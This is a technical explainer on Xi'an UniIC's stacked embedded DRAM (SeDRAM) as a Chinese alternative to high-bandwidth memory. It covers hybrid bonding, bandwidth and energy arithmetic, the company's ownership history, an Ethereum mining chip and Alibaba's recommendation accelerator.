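# SeDRAM: Xi'an UniIC's stacked DRAM as a Chinese alternative to high-bandwidth memory

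## Memory bandwidth, HBM and the Xi'an design centre before 2020

SeDRAM, short for stacked embedded DRAM, is a way of attaching memory directly to a processor. Xi'an UniIC Semiconductors, a Chinese chip designer known for short in Chinese as 紫光国芯 (Ziguang Guoxin), developed it. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM is on separate chips some centimetres from the logic die, which does the computing. SeDRAM puts a wafer of DRAM directly on a wafer of logic, and data crosses between them through many thousands of short copper contacts.

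Interest in SeDRAM comes largely from China's limited access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed beside the processor in the same package. The leading AI processors use HBM, but US export controls keep it from Chinese buyers. Whether SeDRAM can replace HBM depends on how much bandwidth its memory connections can provide and on who can manufacture it.

### Why memory holds a processor back

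A processor's arithmetic circuits need a steady supply of numbers from memory. When the numbers arrive more slowly than the circuits can use them, the circuits sit idle, and adding more of them gains nothing. How much this matters depends on the program. One that performs hundreds of operations on each number it fetches loses little time. One that reads through a huge table and does an operation or two on each entry runs at the speed of the memory and no faster. AI chips are often in the second position. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an explainer on chip packaging, cites the memory maker Micron, which in August 2026 called memory a key factor limiting the performance of AI systems. (Micron sells memory, so it would think so, but few chip designers disagree.)

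The relevant measure is bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second:

bandwidth = number of data connections × speed of each ÷ 8

The speed is in gigabits per second (Gb/s). Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes, so the result is in gigabytes per second (GB/s), and 1,000 GB/s is one terabyte per second (TB/s).

A DDR5 module, the ordinary kind of memory that plugs into a circuit board, has 64 data connections running at 6.4 Gb/s each, for a total of 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 51.2 GB/s. One stack of HBM4, the current generation of HBM, has 2,048 data connections running at up to 8 Gb/s each, for a total of about 2 TB/s, or 40 times as much. Nearly all of the gain comes from having 32 times as many connections, since each is only 1.25 times as fast. A processor needs 1.25 seconds to read 64 GB of data from the module and about a thirtieth of a second to read it from the stack.

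The formula gives the maximum bandwidth. Real programs get less, because refreshing the cells and switching between reading and writing both take time. The formula also includes only data connections. A memory chip needs other contacts for power, commands and addresses, so using the total number of contacts from a company's announcement would overstate the bandwidth.

### Inside an HBM stack

JEDEC, the industry's standards body, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies, each holding 24 or 32 gigabits, on top of a base die that handles data going in and out. Sixteen dies of 32 gigabits make 64 GB, the most the standard allows. Products on sale are smaller. Samsung, for example, ships 12-die stacks with up to 36 GB. The whole stack has to fit within 775 micrometres (µm), the thickness of a standard silicon wafer, because a taller one would stick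 up above the processor next to it. Manufacturers therefore grind each die down to about 30 to 50 µm.

Signals from the upper dies travel down through vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). To make one, the manufacturer etches a narrow, deep hole into a finished wafer, lines it with an insulator and a barrier that keeps copper out of the silicon, and fills it with copper. Grinding the back of the wafer then exposes the copper's lower end. A reference TSV from imec, a Belgian research institute, is 5 µm across and 50 µm deep. A single die of HBM2, an older generation, already held more than 5,000 TSVs by Nvidia's count.

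Microbumps, small copper pillars capped with solder, sit between adjacent dies. Their pitch, or centre-to-centre distance, was around 40 µm for a long time, but the Korean maker SK hynix now uses about 30 µm in its HBM.

The wires on a circuit board are too wide and too far apart to carry 2,048 connections to a chip, so the stack and the processor both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring inside it. According to Silicon Almanac, this wiring is at least ten times as dense as a circuit board's, and the gap between stack and processor is under a tenth of a millimetre. The wires are longer than the gap because they have to reach the right spot under each chip. On one research chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, they are up to nearly 4.9 mm long. Data travels down through the stack, across the interposer and up into the processor.

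The makers advertise faster stacks than the standard requires. SK hynix states over 10 Gb/s per connection, which by the formula is over 2,560 GB/s. Samsung states 11.7 Gb/s per connection and a bandwidth of up to 3.3 TB/s, but 11.7 Gb/s on 2,048 connections gives just under 3.0 TB/s. Reaching 3.3 TB/s would take about 12.9 Gb/s, so the higher figure presumably describes a best case. For comparison with SeDRAM, the standard's figure is 2 TB/s per stack, and the fastest maker offers roughly 3 TB/s.

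### Copper on copper

Hybrid bonding, the other way to join two pieces of silicon, uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, with the copper pads less than 2.5 nanometres below the surrounding insulating layer. When the surfaces are pressed together, the insulating layers stick. Heat then expands the copper until the pads on the two sides meet and fuse.

Hybrid bonding is attractive because it fits more contacts into a given area. The contacts lie in a grid, so halving the pitch quadruples their number. A square millimetre has room for 25 × 25 = 625 contacts at a pitch of 40 µm and 100 × 100 = 10,000 at 10 µm. Imec expects soldered joints to reach their limit somewhere between 10 and 5 µm, while hybrid bonds can go finer.

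Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, so a chip with more connections can run each one more slowly for the same bandwidth. HBM4 reaches 2,048 GB/s with 2,048 connections at 8 Gb/s each. A chip with 16,384 connections reaches the same total at 1 Gb/s each, and at a pitch of 10 µm their contacts take up only about 1.6 square millimetres.

Slower signals need less circuitry, which saves silicon area and power. At 8 Gb/s a bit lasts an eighth of a nanosecond, and the circuits at either end have to drive the wire hard, time the signal very precisely, and correct for the distortion it picks up over several millimetres. At 1 Gb/s, across a contact a few micrometres long, a fairly simple driver is enough.

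A shorter path also saves energy. Sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire, and a shorter wire takes less energy because it has less capacitance. This energy is measured in picojoules per bit (pJ/bit), where a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. At 2,048 GB/s, the bandwidth of one stack, about 16.4 trillion bits move every second, so each picojoule per bit adds about 16 watts.

Memory stacked on a processor is exposed to the processor's heat, which DRAM tolerates badly, and each layer can have no more area than the chip beneath it. HBM makers have also been slow to adopt hybrid bonding, even for joining DRAM to DRAM inside the stack. JEDEC raised the permitted height of a stack from 720 to 775 µm, which left room for microbumps in HBM4, and SK hynix doesn't expect to use hybrid bonds in its HBM before the next generation, HBM5.

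### From Infineon to Unigroup

UniIC had designed ordinary memory and changed hands several times before it took up this problem. *紫光国芯拟IPO 将加码存储芯片研发* (何, 2026), a China Securities Journal article on the firm's plan to list its shares, traces UniIC to the memory division of a research centre that the German chipmaker Infineon set up in Xi'an in 2004. Infineon was then the world's third-largest supplier of memory.

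An Infineon holding company in the Netherlands registered the company itself two years later, on 24 April 2006, as Infineon's memory-products company in Xi'an, with a capital of 5 million US dollars. Infineon was then splitting off its memory business under the name Qimonda, and the Xi'an board had voted to take the new name six days before the registration. The company received its licence in Qimonda's name in July. The fullest record of the company is a history of its share capital, 紫光国芯's *关于公司设立以来股本演变情况的说明及其董事、监事、高级管理人员的确认意见*, which the directors signed off for an earlier listing.

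紫光国芯 (2024), replying to a stock exchange's questions about the firm's past, said that the 2008 financial crisis had hit the chip industry and that Qimonda's Dutch holding company was looking for assets to sell before it declared bankruptcy. 何 puts the bankruptcy before the sale and dates both to 2009. The two accounts may refer to different companies, since the seller was one holding company within a larger group. The buyer, a Hong Kong subsidiary of the Chinese computer maker Inspur, paid 3 million yuan for the whole Xi'an firm, which became Xi'an Sinochip (西安华芯).

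| Registered | Stake | Seller | Buyer | Price (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 100% | Qimonda's Dutch holding company | Inspur (Hong Kong) | 3.00 |
| December 2009 | 51% | Inspur (Hong Kong) | Shandong Sinochip | 1.53 |
| December 2009 | 24% | Inspur (Hong Kong) | Yibite Technology | 0.72 |
| March 2011 | 25% | Inspur (Hong Kong) | Xingbao, a British Virgin Islands company | 0.75 |
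| July 2015 | 25% | Xingbao | Hong Kong subsidiary of Tongfang Guoxin | 43.75 |
| December 2015 | 51% | Shandong Sinochip | Tongfang Guoxin | 89.27 |
| April 2017 | 24% | Yibite Technology | Tongfang Guoxin, by then under a new name | 48.36 |
| June 2018 | 25% | The Hong Kong subsidiary | Its listed parent, the former Tongfang Guoxin | 43.75 |

Inspur's part was smaller than short accounts usually suggest. It bought on behalf of Shandong Sinochip, a company founded in 2008 by Inspur's listed arm and two state investors from Shandong province, and within six months it had passed on three quarters of the shares at cost. The Xi'an firm's net assets fell from 41 million yuan at the start of 2009 to 6 million at the end. By August 2010 its debts exceeded its assets, after it lost 10 million yuan in eight months on sales of little more than that.

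The firm recovered, and in 2015 an appraiser valued it at 175 million yuan. Xingbao sold its quarter stake for 58 times what it had paid four years before. The buyer, the listed chip company Tongfang Guoxin, brought the firm into Unigroup, a technology group under Tsinghua University. In December 2015 Xi'an Sinochip took its present name, which includes Ziguang, the Chinese for Unigroup. The listed company also changed its name. For a time around 2017 it was called 紫光国芯, the name its Xi'an subsidiary uses today, and by mid-2018 it had become Unigroup Guoxin Microelectronics, or 紫光国微. An article from those years about "紫光国芯" may well be about the parent.

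Unigroup Guoxin Microelectronics still owned the whole firm at the end of 2019. Tsinghua University approved the firm's transfer to Unigroup Storage, another company in the group, in October 2019, but according to 紫光国芯, the parties did not sign the deal until 3 March 2020 and registered the change a day later. 何's date of 2019 for the transfer is therefore too early. Appraisers valued the firm at 221 million yuan at the end of 2018, almost the same as a year earlier, so they apparently expected no sudden growth.

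### A memory designer without a factory

Infineon and Qimonda made their own chips. When the Xi'an engineers lost their parent company, they became a fabless design house, one without its own chip factory, and UniIC remains one. According to UniIC's annual report for 2025 (紫光国芯, *2025年度报告*), the company decides what a chip should do, designs and checks the circuits, pays for the masks that carry the pattern onto the wafer, and sells the finished product. Foundries make the wafers, and other contractors package and test the chips. The only manufacturing UniIC does itself is assembling some memory modules.

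Relying on outside foundries is common and comfortable for designers of most kinds of chip, because several foundries compete for the work. It is harder for DRAM designers, because DRAM capacitors need a manufacturing process that logic factories don't have, and the companies that do have it mostly make memory to sell under their own names. The choice is even narrower on the Chinese mainland, where Caixin's *Memory Chipmaker ChangXin Seeks $4.2 Billion in IPO Amid AI Boom* (2026) describes ChangXin, founded in 2016, as the only volume producer of DRAM. A fabless designer also can't move the process to smaller cells on its own, so the density of its memory depends on whichever foundry will take the order. UniIC lists its reliance on a few suppliers among its main risks, and says geopolitics and trade disputes could cut off its supply.

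Such a firm does control the layout of the memory. It can divide the memory into many small blocks and give each block its own data connections, as a chip with thousands of slow connections requires. A company that buys finished DRAM chips has to accept the few data connections that the standard provides. To turn its design into a product, though, UniIC would need manufacturers for the DRAM and logic wafers and a factory able to bond them.

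## 2020: a DRAM wafer bonded to a logic wafer

UniIC's bonding partner was Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (XMC), another Unigroup subsidiary. The two firms presented SeDRAM on 14 December 2020 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a yearly conference on chip technology. The programme from IEDM (2020) lists 33 authors for their paper, including 21 at UniIC, six at XMC and two at Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry. Powerchip makes DRAM to order, so it presumably supplied the memory wafers.

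An ordinary chip of LPDDR4X, a low-power memory for phones, has its memory cells on the same die as the circuits that control them, test them and exchange data with the outside. *A Stacked Embedded DRAM Array for LPDDR4/4X using Hybrid Bonding 3D Integration* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that keeps the cell array on a DRAM wafer and moves the other circuits to a logic wafer. A DRAM process makes good capacitors but rather slow transistors, so both parts benefit from being made separately. The split also places a logic die directly against the memory, and a designer can put a processor on that die.

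The same team later described the 4-gigabit design at greater length in *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *Electronics*, 2023). The article contains the comparison with HBM and a method for testing the bonds.

### From two wafers to one chip

One foundry makes the DRAM wafer and another makes the logic wafer, each on its usual process. The two designs must have the same die size and matching positions for every contact, but the processes can be generations apart. *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip for Alibaba that joins 25-nanometre DRAM to 55-nanometre logic, and cites the IEDM paper for the bonding.

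Both wafers then go to XMC, which began planning its stacking technology in 2012, had a two-wafer process by 2016, and branded the technology 3DLink in 2020. It is used in depth sensors, among other products, to stack a layer of light detectors on a layer of logic. Sun Peng, XMC's chief operating officer and a co-author of the IEDM paper, argues in a company statement that stacking lets customers get the performance they want from mature processes when advanced ones are expensive and hard to secure. That argument suits a Chinese foundry's interests, but it also fairly describes its customers' position.

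XMC turns one wafer over and bonds it to the other face to face, with the wired sides touching. Signals therefore pass between the top wiring of the two dies without crossing any silicon. The contacts in Niu and colleagues' chip are 3 µm apart, so about 111,000 fit in a square millimetre, compared with about 1,100 for SK hynix's microbumps, which are 30 µm apart.

Bonding leaves the wired faces of both wafers inside the stack, so power and outside signals need another way in. The usual solution is to grind down the back of one wafer and run TSVs through it to new pads on the surface. XMC's *3D IC Platform* offers both TSVs and hybrid bonding.

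Finally, a saw cuts the bonded pair into chips, which go into packages. The memory is already on the processor, so the package needs no silicon interposer to connect them. Because the saw cuts both wafers along the same lines, the two dies are the same size. Niu and colleagues' dies both measure 25.24 × 23.86 mm. If the logic needs less area than the memory, the customer pays for logic silicon with little on it.

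### Plain buffers in place of a PHY

Data leaves an ordinary memory chip through a PHY, short for physical-layer interface. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (2025), a tutorial from the memory-interface maker Rambus, describes the PHY as the analogue circuits that drive signals across the wires and control their voltage and timing. Both ends of the connection need these circuits.

DRAM needs a PHY because its outside connections run much faster than its cells. An LPDDR4X chip fetches 16 bits at a time from the array for each outside connection and sends them out one after another. At the standard's top speed of 4,266 Mb/s, each of the 16 internal wires carries 4,266 ÷ 16 ≈ 267 Mb/s. SeDRAM takes the internal wires straight to the logic die instead of combining them into a few fast connections, which very likely explains why its connections run at almost the same speed, 266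 Mb/s.

At that speed and distance, the signal needs almost no conditioning. Engineers start to worry about reflections when a wire is longer than about a twentieth of the signal's wavelength. *A Cross-Process Signal Integrity Analysis (CPSIA) Method* (Jiang, Jia et al., 2024) gives the wavelength at 1 GHz as about 16 cm, so the limit is 8 mm, and SeDRAM's vertical links are under 10 µm long. An HBM4 connection at 8 Gb/s switches at up to 4 GHz, where the limit is about 2 mm, and its wires across the interposer can be longer than that.

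Timing requirements are also relaxed. Jiang, Jia and colleagues simulated a later version with two DRAM layers and found that interference between neighbouring links makes the timing uncertain by 31 to 62 picoseconds. A bit at 266 Mb/s lasts about 3,760 picoseconds, so the uncertainty is under 2% of the bit's duration. At HBM4's 8 Gb/s, the same uncertainty would take up a quarter to a half of it. SeDRAM therefore uses buffers, the simple amplifying gates that drive wires inside any digital chip.

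Wang and colleagues write "No" for SeDRAM in the PHY row of their comparison, but Niu and colleagues place "memory controllers and PHYs" on their logic die. They probably use "PHY" to mean a simpler circuit, since the design still needs one to align the data with the clock.

Leaving out the PHY makes SeDRAM harder to simulate. In HBM, the interface circuits separate the memory from the processor, so engineers can analyse each on its own. Without that boundary, SeDRAM's designers have to simulate the DRAM circuits, logic circuits and bonds together, using data from three manufacturing processes, and standard design software doesn't support this.

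### Where 0.88 picojoules per bit comes from

Bai and colleagues report that moving a bit between logic and memory takes 0.88 pJ. At the 4-gigabit part's full bandwidth of 136 GB/s, these transfers use just under one watt.

The bond accounts for almost none of this energy. Jiang, Jia and colleagues calculate that a vertical link adds about 10 femtofarads of capacitance. Charging it to 1.1 volts takes 10 × 1.1² ≈ 12 femtojoules, or 0.012 pJ, so most of the 0.88 pJ must go into the circuits and longer wires on the two dies.

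The missing PHY can't explain the whole saving either. *Fine-Grained DRAM* (O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) divides the energy of HBM2 into three parts: opening a row of cells, moving the data across the dies, and driving the outside connections. Driving the outside connections used only a small share. Moving the data used more, because bits from all over the die had to travel to one shared interface. In SeDRAM, each block of memory has its own contacts to the logic beneath it, so the bits travel a much shorter distance. This layout is possible because each contact takes little space and energy, but the short wires probably save more energy than the missing PHY does.

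The 0.88 pJ/bit figure appears to include most of the energy of reading the cells, based on a rough check using Niu and colleagues' chip, which they also rate at 0.88 pJ/bit. Its DRAM uses 300 milliwatts per gigabit of capacity and delivers 38.4 GB/s per gigabit, or about 307 billion bits per second. That works out to 0.98 pJ/bit for the whole DRAM die, assuming they measured the power at full bandwidth. A program that jumps around in memory would use more energy per bit, because it would open a whole row of cells to use a few bits.

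Wang and colleagues put SeDRAM's energy per bit at 12% of that of GDDR6, the memory on graphics cards, and HBM3's at 53%. If SeDRAM uses 0.88 pJ/bit, HBM3 uses about 3.9 pJ/bit. Supplying 896 GB/s, the bandwidth of one HBM3 stack, would then take about 6 watts with SeDRAM and 28 with HBM3. Researchers still rely on the 2020 figure. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives 0.66 to 0.88 pJ/bit for bonded DRAM, and *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a design for a different kind of stacked DRAM, gives a range that ends at 0.88.

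### The figure of 34 GB/s per gigabit

The bandwidth follows from the formula for any memory:

4,096 connections × 266 Mb/s ÷ 8 ≈ 136 GB/s

This is 34 GB/s for each of the part's 4 gigabits, the figure given in the IEDM paper's title. Each gigabit has 1,024 data connections. Niu and colleagues' slides for the Alibaba chip show eight banks of cells per gigabit, with 128 connections for each bank.

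The bonds could carry far more data. At a pitch of 3 µm, 4,096 contacts fit into 0.04 square millimetres, while a gigabit of Niu and colleagues' DRAM covers 16 square millimetres. Their contacts are spread evenly over the die, partly because they also hold the two dies together. The number of wires brought out of the array and the speed of the memory cells limit the bandwidth.

The 136 GB/s is also available only to circuits on the bonded logic die. If UniIC sold the part as an ordinary LPDDR4X chip, its 32 external data connections, at 4.266 Gbit/s each, would carry at most about 17 GB/s, an eighth as much.

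Wang and colleagues set the part beside three published memory chips:

| | GDDR6 | HBM2E | HBM3 | SeDRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Speed of each (Mb/s) | 16,384 | 4,096 | 7,168 | 266 |
| Total bandwidth (GB/s) | 64 | 512 | 896 | 136 |
| Capacity (gigabits) | 8 | 128 | 192 | 4 |
| Bandwidth per gigabit (GB/s) | 8 | 4 | 4.7 | 34 |
| Energy per bit (GDDR6 = 100%) | 100% | 80% | 53% | 12% |

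The paper's arithmetic is correct apart from a small inconsistency. It uses 1,024 megabytes to the gigabyte for the three rival chips but 1,000 for SeDRAM. Using 1,024 for SeDRAM as well gives it 133 GB/s, or about 33 GB/s per gigabit, which doesn't materially change the comparison.

SeDRAM has seven times HBM3's bandwidth per gigabit, but the HBM3 stack has 6.6 times the total bandwidth and holds 48 times as much data.

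Bandwidth per gigabit measures how quickly a processor can read the entire memory. SeDRAM takes 3.7 milliseconds to deliver its half a gigabyte, and the HBM3 stack takes 27 milliseconds to deliver its 24 gigabytes. A program that repeatedly reads all its data will run faster on the memory with the higher ratio, provided the data fits.

This is a strange way to rank memory technologies, though. It places GDDR6 well above HBM3, although the HBM3 stack has 14 times the bandwidth. Larger capacity also lowers the score. The HBM3 stack in the table has twelve DRAM dies of 16 gigabits each. A stack of four such dies with the same connections to the processor would have the same bandwidth but score 14 GB/s per gigabit, three times as much as the twelve-die stack. Part of SeDRAM's lead therefore comes from its very small capacity.

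SeDRAM's bandwidth grows with its capacity. Each additional gigabit adds 1,024 connections, while the number of connections in an HBM stack stays the same however many dies it contains. Forty-eight of the 4-gigabit parts would match the HBM3 stack's capacity and provide about 6.5 TB/s.

At 16 square millimetres per gigabit, 192 gigabits of DRAM would cover 3,072 square millimetres, but a standard lithography machine can expose at most about 858 (26 × 33 mm) at once. A single layer of 858 square millimetres, the largest chip the machine can normally make, holds about 53 gigabits, or 6.7 GB, with a bandwidth of around 1.8 TB/s. This is twice the bandwidth of the HBM3 stack but less than a third of its capacity, and a large AI processor usually has several HBM stacks. To compete on capacity, UniIC would have to add more layers of DRAM, which it later did.

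### Good dies bonded to bad ones

Every wafer has some defective dies. HBM makers test their dies and stack only those that work. Chiu, Guo and colleagues, at the memory maker Micron, call this the preferred method for HBM because wafer yields are still immature and customers want many dies per stack. SeDRAM's manufacturers can test a wafer before bonding but can't remove its bad dies, so a good logic die may be bonded under a bad memory die, and both must then be scrapped.

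The yields therefore multiply. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that each wafer has 500 dies, that 90% of the DRAM dies and 80% of the logic dies work, and that 99.5% of the pairs bond correctly. The share of working chips is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.995 ≈ 0.716

or 358 chips. Along the way, 40 good logic dies and 90 good memory dies go to waste because their partners are faulty. A manufacturer who could pick out the good dies first would get about 398 chips from the same wafers, if bonding went equally well, and would have 50 good memory dies left over.

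Bonding whole wafers is, however, more efficient at high volumes and aligns the contacts more accurately than placing dies one at a time, according to *YAP+* (2025), a model of hybrid-bonding yields. Mature processes lose fewer dies, and DRAM makers routinely build in spare rows and columns of cells to replace faulty ones. In the example, raising the yield of both wafers to 95% would raise the combined yield to about 90%. The loss matters most when the logic is expensive and difficult to make, as it is for a leading AI processor.

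The 99.5% in the example is XMC's own claim. In an article on the launch of 3DLink, XMC calls it the "bonding yield" without saying whether it is a share of wafers, dies or something else. It can't be the yield of finished chips, since that also depends on the wafers.

### Testing contacts that nobody can reach

After bonding, a test needle can't reach between the two wafers, and the contacts are much too close together for one anyway. Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Build Billions of Bumps* concludes that contacts at the finest pitches can no longer be inspected or tested individually, and recommends test circuits inside the chip.

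UniIC had moved its test circuits to the logic die from the start. In the simplest test, these circuits write data into the memory and read it back. This checks the bonds only indirectly, because a wrong bit may come from a faulty cell, buffer or contact. A direct test sends a known signal through the contact itself, so engineers can tell a bonding problem from a bad memory die. Wang and colleagues cover both kinds of test, and list a fast test of the bond connections as one of the article's three main contributions, along with the SeDRAM architecture and a way of extending its bandwidth. The test needs to be fast because every chip has thousands of contacts to check, and time on a test machine costs money.

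Jiang, Jia and colleagues report that fewer than one signal bond in ten million fails. Whether that rate is low enough depends on the size of the memory, because larger memories need more bonds. The 4-gigabit part has 4,096 data connections, so with one bond for each, a failure would spoil at most about one chip in 2,400. The largest DRAM they consider, at 64 gigabits, needs 300,000 bonds for critical signals. At one failure in ten million, about 3% of those chips would have a broken bond.

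To guard against failed bonds, they give each data or command signal two bonds side by side, so that it gets through if either works. Power connections get four, mainly to reduce electrical resistance, and test signals get one. They report a 3% improvement in yield from doubling. The failure rate predicts exactly that figure, so they may have calculated it rather than measured it. The calculation also assumes that neighbouring bonds fail independently, but a speck of dust can hold the wafers apart over an area much wider than two contacts, causing both bonds to fail.

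## 2021 to 2023: mining chips, an Alibaba accelerator and multilayer stacks

UniIC's next published design put 384 processor cores on the logic die, which had held no processor in the 4-gigabit memory chip of 2020. Xiping Jiang, Fengguo Zuo and colleagues presented the design in November 2021 at the Asian Solid-State Circuits Conference (A-SSCC) in Busan, as *A 1596GB/s 48Gb Embedded DRAM 384-Core SoC with Hybrid Bonding Integration*. A journal version followed in 2022.

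### A 384-core hashing chip

The cores compute Keccak, a hash function that turns any input into a short, random-looking number. Keccak is the basis of the SHA-3 security standard, and Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used it in mining.

The chip has 48 gigabits (6 GB) of DRAM and 49,152 data connections. The speed of each connection follows from the total bandwidth:

1,596 GB/s × 8 ÷ 49,152 ≈ 0.260 Gb/s, or 260 Mb/s

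This is the same speed as the 266 Mb/s of the 2020 part, and it looks slightly slower only because of the units. At 266 Mb/s, the connections carry exactly 1,596 GB/s if a gigabyte has 1,024 megabytes. The chip's memory is equivalent to twelve of the 2020 parts side by side.

Each core's share is 128 connections and 16 MB of memory. One bank in the DRAM that UniIC supplied for Alibaba's chip soon afterwards is also 16 MB, so each core probably has its own bank. A core that mostly reads its own bank doesn't have to wait for other cores.

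The whole chip uses 55 watts. At 0.88 pJ/bit, moving data at full bandwidth would take about 11.5 watts, leaving most of the power for the cores and their supporting circuits.

The die is over 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can expose. Its size makes thermal stress and package yield harder to control. Silicon expands much less than the package beneath it when both warm up, and the mismatch is worst at the corners of a large die. This can bend the package or crack its solder joints. A failure at this stage wastes a DRAM die and a logic die that have already been successfully bonded.

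### The Jasminer X4

A closely related chip went on sale at about the same time in the Jasminer X4, an Ethereum mining machine from the Chinese company SunLune. ASIC Miner Value, a site that lists mining machines, gives its release date as November 2021. *SunLune Technology P3J706-01 (Jasminer X4 ASIC) Stacked Embedded DRAM (SeDRAM) Memory Floorplan*, by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, identified the memory in the machine's processor as a UniIC DRAM die marked DH40G. The logic die was made on XMC's 40-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *SunLune Technology Jasmier X4 Ethereum Miner ASIC XMC 40nm CMOS Process*. Yole SystemPlus' teardown, *DBI Process in Jasminer X4-Q Mining ASIC*, found copper contacts spaced less than 5 µm apart between the two dies.

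The X4's processor differs from the A-SSCC chip. It has 5 GB (40 gigabits) of memory on a die of 678 square millimetres, and a bandwidth of up to 1 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fanless Ethereum Mining Box Looks Like a PS2, Promises 65 MH/s*. That is at most 25 GB/s per gigabit, about three quarters of the A-SSCC chip's figure. Both chips have UniIC memory, hybrid bonding and a die of unusual size, and both use Keccak.

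The X4 matters more to SeDRAM than the conference chip because anyone could buy an X4. TechInsights' *China breaks through restrictions with advanced chiplet strategy* (2023) calls the X4's direct bond between DRAM and logic the first in the industry.

### Why Ethereum mining suited SeDRAM

Ethereum miners competed to find an input whose hash fell below a set threshold, which took an enormous number of guesses. The network's designers didn't want specialised chips to take over, as they had in Bitcoin, so they made guessing depend on memory. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, from random places in a table of several gigabytes, so fast arithmetic gave a chip no advantage if its memory was slow.

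The X4's processor makes 65 million guesses per second, so it reads

65,000,000 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 532 GB/s

This is about half of its maximum bandwidth. Random reads normally lose some bandwidth because the memory has to open a new row of cells for almost every one. The processor uses about 23 watts.

Mining avoided most of SeDRAM's weaknesses. The table was small enough to fit on one chip, and each chip worked alone, so SunLune didn't need fast links between chips. The arithmetic was simple enough for a 40-nanometre process. Occasional memory errors did little harm because a miner can check a winning guess before submitting it. Few other programs need so much bandwidth but so little memory capacity, computing power and communication between chips.

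The memory was only just large enough, though. Ethereum's table started at 1 GB in 2015 and grew by 8 MB every 30,000 blocks of transactions, or roughly every five days. After 512 increases, in the second half of 2022, it would no longer fit in 5 GB. A specification sheet from the retailer Viperatech, *Jasminer X4-C 1U Blade Server*, lists an "ETH Deadline" of October 2022, which presumably refers to this limit. For Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency whose table grows half as fast, the deadline is February 2029.

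Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, in which people deposit coins for the right to confirm transactions. The X4 could still mine Ethereum Classic and other small currencies, but these paid out much less in total, and many former Ethereum miners immediately moved to them. A few months before the switch, Tom's Hardware calculated that a single-chip X4 machine costing $1,449 earned about $2.85 a day and would take over 500 days to pay for itself, or perhaps twice that after the switch. Even the longer estimate was probably optimistic because so many machines were competing for the remaining coins.

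The switch took away the main market for the only SeDRAM product that outside firms had taken apart and confirmed. Alibaba had already tried the technology on a different problem.

### Alibaba's recommendation chip

The accelerator came from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm. Niu and colleagues presented it in February 2022 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), which is more prestigious than the similarly named A-SSCC. Thirteen of the 19 authors, including the first and last, worked at Alibaba, and the other six worked at UniIC.

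The DRAM die consists of 36 blocks, each holding one gigabit in a 4 × 4 mm square, which gives the density in the paper's title, 64 megabits per square millimetre. With each connection running at 300 Mb/s, the 36 blocks together provide 1.38 TB/s. The logic die has 36 matching blocks, each with a memory controller for the DRAM above it. An on-chip bus lets a block reach memory elsewhere on the die.

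Alibaba's two computing engines use only four of the 36 gigabits of memory, at a combined 153.6 GB/s, and cover about 13 of the logic die's 602 square millimetres. The recommendation program had access to a ninth of the whole die's 1.38 TB/s bandwidth.

A recommendation system, such as the one that chooses products to show a shopper, first turns the shopper and the products into lists of numbers called features. This takes a lot of arithmetic, and a GPU usually does it. The system then searches the catalogue for products whose features fit the shopper's. In Niu and colleagues' system, the search accounted for about 90% of the delay and 83% of the energy, so they moved it next to the memory. It has two stages:

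- The match engine compares the shopper's 512-bit fingerprint with those of 40,000 products. It counts the bits that differ and keeps the 1,000 closest products. To do so, it maintains a sorted structure called a heap with the worst of the current 1,000 at the top, so that one comparison is enough to reject most candidates.
- The neural engine runs a small three-layer neural network on more detailed features of those 1,000 products, with 1,024 numbers for each. The network estimates how well each product fits the shopper, and the match engine then picks the best 100.

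Only the list of 100 products has to leave the chip. An ordinary computer would have to move the fingerprints and features from separate memory chips to the processor for every search, unless they were already in the processor's cache.

### Where "9 times faster" comes from

The chip answered 401 queries per second, compared with a theoretical 512. Niu and colleagues attribute the gap to start-up delays and to memory overheads such as refresh. They report that the chip was 9.78 times as fast as a conventional system and 317 times as energy-efficient. The conventional system was an Intel Xeon Gold 5220, a general-purpose server processor, running the same task in PyTorch, a standard neural-network library. The speed ratio implies that the Xeon answered about 41 queries per second.

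The chip's efficiency score of 184 queries per second per watt implies a power of 2.18 watts, which is exactly the logic die's 0.98 watts plus 0.3 watts for each of the four gigabits in use. That leaves out the other 32 gigabits, which a working product would either use or not include, and the circuit board that controlled the test. The published ratios imply about 71 watts for the Xeon, whose power was read from its own energy counters through a program called PyRAPL. The 317-fold gain therefore comes from running about ten times as fast on about a thirty-third of the power.

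Neither number measures how much the bonded memory contributed. The neural network has about 541,000 weights, and the chip runs it 1,000 times per query. Counting each multiplication and addition separately, that is 1.08 billion operations, which take 1.8 milliseconds at the neural engine's rated speed of 600 billion per second. At the theoretical 512 queries per second, each query takes 1.95 milliseconds, so arithmetic takes up over 90% of the time. The 40,000 fingerprints take up only 2.56 MB. The match engine's share of the DRAM can deliver them in about 0.03 milliseconds, and they would also fit in the Xeon's 24.75 MB cache.

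Most of the speedup in this test probably came from replacing a general-purpose processor with circuits built for one task. The same engines might have done nearly as well with ordinary DRAM. Bandwidth would matter more with a larger catalogue. The fingerprints of four million products would fill 256 MB and take at least 3.3 milliseconds to read. A fairer test of SeDRAM would run the same engines on both kinds of memory.

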